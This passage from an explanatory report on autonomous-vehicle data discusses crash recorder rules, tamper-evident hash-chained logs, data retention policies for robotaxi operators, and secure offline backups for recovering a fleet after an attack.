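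Deleting data early protects privacy, but the law may require data from a crash to be kept. California's Vehicle Code requires an autonomous vehicle to have a separate device that saves sensor data from at least the 30 seconds before a collision. The device must store the data in read-only form, and the manufacturer must preserve it for three years.

Ordinary event data recorders save much less, keeping only a few seconds of speed, braking and similar values, with no video and no record of what an ADS detected. US rules don't require cars to have a recorder, but they specify what one must record if it is installed. In December 2024 NHTSA decided to lengthen the recording period before a crash from 5 seconds to 20. China has a mandatory standard for automated-driving recorders, GB 44497-2024. Under the 2026 UN rules, vehicles keep their safety records on board, but manufacturers have to retrieve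 some of the data to meet their reporting duty.

The data Tesla vehicles upload may not be enough for an investigator. Tesla's *Data Provision Disclosure* warns that battery power, connectivity and other limits can restrict the data, which "may not capture an entire event". A protected recorder in the vehicle therefore has to hold the full record.

Investigators also need to know that nobody has edited it. Cruise left the dragging of the pedestrian out of its first reports on the 2023 crash, and in 2024 it agreed to pay NHTSA a $1.5 million penalty. A recorder can make later changes visible by linking each entry to the one before:

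fingerprint(n) = SHA-256(entry n + fingerprint(n − 1))

If the vehicle signs the latest fingerprint and sends it to an outside party every few minutes, the operator can't change or remove an earlier entry without detection. The fingerprint reveals nothing about the contents, so this method works with all three storage designs. It can't show that the sensors were right or recover data that the recorder never logged.

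The companies' public statements are vague about everything else. Tesla says it keeps personal data only as long as necessary for its purpose and aims for the shortest period possible. May Mobility says it permanently deletes logs and data when their retention periods end. Neither gives a number of days, so a rider can't tell whether data from last month's trip is still on a server.

A usable policy would set a retention period for each type of data. A robotaxi company might delete live video at the end of a session, make trip locations less precise after 30 days and keep fault logs for the life of the part. After an incident, it would suspend deletion only for the relevant records. The company could test the policy by searching for data that should have been deleted.

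### Backups for recovery

The operator needs backups that will survive an attack, even if an intruder deletes or encrypts everything on its servers. These should include the maps, vehicle and server configurations, and software images needed to get the fleet running again. Ali and colleagues treat cloud-trained models as safety-relevant software that needs validation and rollback, so the backups should also include each released model and its test results.

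The operator should keep at least one backup offline, where an intruder with a stolen administrator login can't reach it. It should sign the files when it makes the backup and keep the signing key elsewhere, so that staff can detect a map or configuration that an intruder altered afterwards. A signature won't reveal changes made before the backup, so older copies are useful too, even though their maps won't show recent roadworks and the cars will have to rely on their sensors there.

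These backups should leave out passengers' trips and video. Flüpke and Kreil suspected that the exposed Volkswagen files were backups from a larger pool of data. Deleting a trip from the main database doesn't remove it from a forgotten backup. If a company needs backups of personal data, it can encrypt each month's records with a separate key and destroy that key when the retention period ends.

An untested backup may be incomplete, or its decryption key may have been on the server that an attacker wiped. A proper test starts with empty servers and a parked vehicle. Staff first restore the certificate authority, because nothing else can authenticate without it, and then the update repositories, the backend and the maps.

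The test should also measure time. If 3,000 cars each need 20 gigabytes of maps and software, sending the 60 terabytes over a 10-gigabit-per-second connection takes more than 13 hours. Cars that keep a verified copy on board can skip most of that download.
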